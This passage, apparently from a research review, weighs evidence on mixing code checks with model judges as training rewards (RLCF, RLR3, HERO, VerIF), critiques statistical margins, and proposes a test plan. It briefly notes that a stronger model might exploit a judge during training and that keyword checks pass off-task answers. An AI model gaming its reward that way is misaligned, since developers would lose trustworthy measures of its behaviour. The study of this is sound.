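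The following explanations are conjecture. RLCF samples response pairs from the model it will train, and a model without instruction tuning has learned to continue text rather than answer requests. More of its responses are probably incoherent or off-task, and a keyword check passes them anyway, as it did with the jumbled Spanish translation. With an instruction-tuned model, both responses usually answer the request, so the program is more likely to pick the better one.

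Tao and colleagues saw this kind of output in a related model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which often mixed languages and wrote irrelevant text early in reinforcement learning. They therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct solutions before reinforcement learning.

The filter could make matters worse. If code adds pairs to the training set because they differ on a keyword, they may displace pairs in which only one response answers the request. This would most hurt a model that hasn't yet learned to answer.

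Faulty programs alone are a less likely cause. Unlike the earlier method AutoIF, RLCF doesn't test its programs on sample cases, but it presumably used the same programs for the instruction-tuned model, which improved. An unlucky run could also produce the whole pattern, because each column of the table comes from a single trained model.

A developer can avoid the problem by starting with supervised fine-tuning, which alone raised the untuned model's FollowBench score to 55.8, slightly above the judge-only result. Alternatively, the developer can count a program's verdict only if the response is a coherent attempt at the task.

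### Adding finer scores to an answer check

RLR3 and HERO start from a program that checks the final answer and test whether more detailed scoring helps. Yu and colleagues trained a model on three sets of questions about images, once with answer checking alone and once with the full RLR3 reward. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 across fifteen benchmarks.

| Training set | Answer check only | RLR3 | Gain | Benchmarks better / equal / worse |
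|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 | 10 / 1 / 4 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 | 12 / 1 / 2 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 | 9 / 0 / 6 |

RLR3 does better in all three sets, but the gains are small and the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. RLR3 adds rubric items, a gate and rescaled scores at the same time, and programs score many of the added items. Also, no run used a judge to score everything.

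Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on these same fifteen benchmarks. If ten equally good checkpoints vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will look about 0.8 points better than it is. Both methods benefit from this, but RLR3 may benefit more because it stayed near its peak for longer and so had more chances at a lucky score. If answer checking had three equally good checkpoints and RLR3 had ten, selection alone would produce a gap of about 0.35 points. However, answer checking often got worse late in training, so comparing the final checkpoints would probably have favoured RLR3 even more.

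HERO reports the largest gain of the five pipelines. Tao and colleagues trained a 4B model on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time and tested it on two sets of problems whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. The table gives the average score over both test sets, which was 47.1 before reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems | Trained on a mixture |
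|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 54.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Program only | 57.1 | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| Prompted 7B judge only | 62.5 | 54.5 | 63.3 |
| HERO | 66.3 | 56.5 | 64.1 |

HERO's lead of 9.2 points over the program and 11.7 over the reward model applies only to training on easy-to-check problems, and both are weak alternatives. A general-purpose model that judged whether each answer was correct came within 3.8 points of HERO after the same training and within 0.8 after mixed training. With about 1,000 test problems and one answer to each, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 2.3 points, so HERO's lead over this judge could be chance in any one training setup. However, HERO was ahead in all three setups, and also in all three on the easy-to-check tests, by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

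A second starting model, OctoThinker-8B, gave smaller gains. On the hard-to-check tests, HERO beat the better of its two components by 2.3 to 3.7 points.

HERO uses a trained reward model instead of a rubric judge, so these figures don't predict how much a hybrid rubric reward would gain. A stronger second grader didn't help in HERO as it did in VerIF. Replacing the 7B reward model with a 72B one raised the easy-to-check average from 62.0 to 62.8 but lowered the score on one hard-to-check set from 73.2 to 71.4.

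### Weaknesses of the evidence

Benchmarks graded by code favour rewards that contain code. Weng and colleagues' checkers test word counts, keywords and required openings, which are also typical IFEval constraints. Before training, they removed 27 prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks, but the training and test constraints are still similar. IFBench is a better test because it was designed to measure whether models generalise to new constraints. Adding code to the reward improved scores less on IFBench, though the starting score was much lower.

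Judged benchmarks have a different bias, because the grader may favor the same qualities as the model that shaped the reward. In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rubrics and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the writing. This could inflate the results for every reward that includes a rubric. It should matter less when comparing rubric rewards with and without code, since both use the same rubrics.

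The judges' preference for longer responses may also inflate the results. On AlpacaEval, RLCF's gain over the instruction-tuned starting model shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.9 after an adjustment for length.

The error margins are probably too narrow. Weng and colleagues give standard deviations over three runs, but these appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, which would leave out variation between training runs with different random seeds. Training doesn't appear to have been repeated for any of the other ablations either.

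There is no human evidence on the mixture itself. Weng and colleagues asked three non-experts to compare 150 pairs of responses without telling them which model had written each one. By majority vote, the trained model beat the untrained model on 76 pairs, lost on 13 and tied on 61. That comparison doesn't isolate what the code contributed. Four model judges compared the same pairs and found only 35 ties by majority, so they may reward some differences that people don't notice or don't mind.

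The models in these tests are also small by late-2026 standards, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and so are most of the judges. On RewardBench v2, the benefit of code shrank as the judge improved, and it may shrink further with current judges. But a stronger model might find more ways to exploit a judge during training, which would make programs more valuable. None of the five papers tests which effect is larger.

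### A minimal test plan

A team with its own prompts can answer the question more directly than these benchmarks do. For the recall notices, the plan could look like this:

1. **Write down the rules first.** Choose the main measure, the training step at which to compare models, and the smallest gain that would justify maintaining the programs.
2. **Rank saved responses.** Sample eight notices for each of 100 prompts, score them with and without programs, and have staff pick the best notice in each group. If both rewards nearly always choose the same notice, training runs are unlikely to reveal much difference.
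3. **Train two versions.** In one, the judge scores all five items separately. In the other, programs score the word limit, date and refund, and the judge scores tone and clarity. Keep the weights and the combining rule identical.
4. **Repeat each version with three random seeds.** Use the step chosen in advance, or select checkpoints on prompts that play no part in the final test.
5. **Check the countable items independently.** Use newly written checkers and recount some notices by hand. If the training counter skips numbers written in digits, using it again in the test would hide the model's mistakes.
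6. **Have staff compare the writing.** Show them one notice from each version in random order, without saying which is which.
7. **Look for damage elsewhere.** Include a few unrelated tasks. After VerIF training, one model gained 3.0 points on school mathematics but lost 1.4 on olympiad problems.

The repeated runs take the most compute. Weng and colleagues' 7B run took about 672 GPU-hours, so six such runs would take about 4,000, not counting the judge. A smaller model or shorter runs would be a reasonable way to reduce this, as long as both versions use the same model and run length.

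Skipping repeat runs saves compute but makes the comparison unreliable. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gain like the 2.1 points from code could easily be luck. With three runs per version, the standard error falls to 0.8, and a difference would have to be about 2.3 points to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level.

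The staff comparison needs a similar margin. If staff compare 200 pairs and call 60 ties, chance alone would split the other 140 about evenly, with a standard deviation of about 6 wins. One version would have to win at least 82 of the 140 before the team could be fairly confident that its notices are better written.

If the hybrid version states more refunds correctly and staff see no difference in the writing, the programs are worth keeping. If it meets the word limit more often but staff prefer the other version's notices, the team should check the word limit's weight before blaming the program. If the two versions do equally well on both measures, the judge was probably handling those items well enough, and the remaining reason to use programs is their lower running cost.
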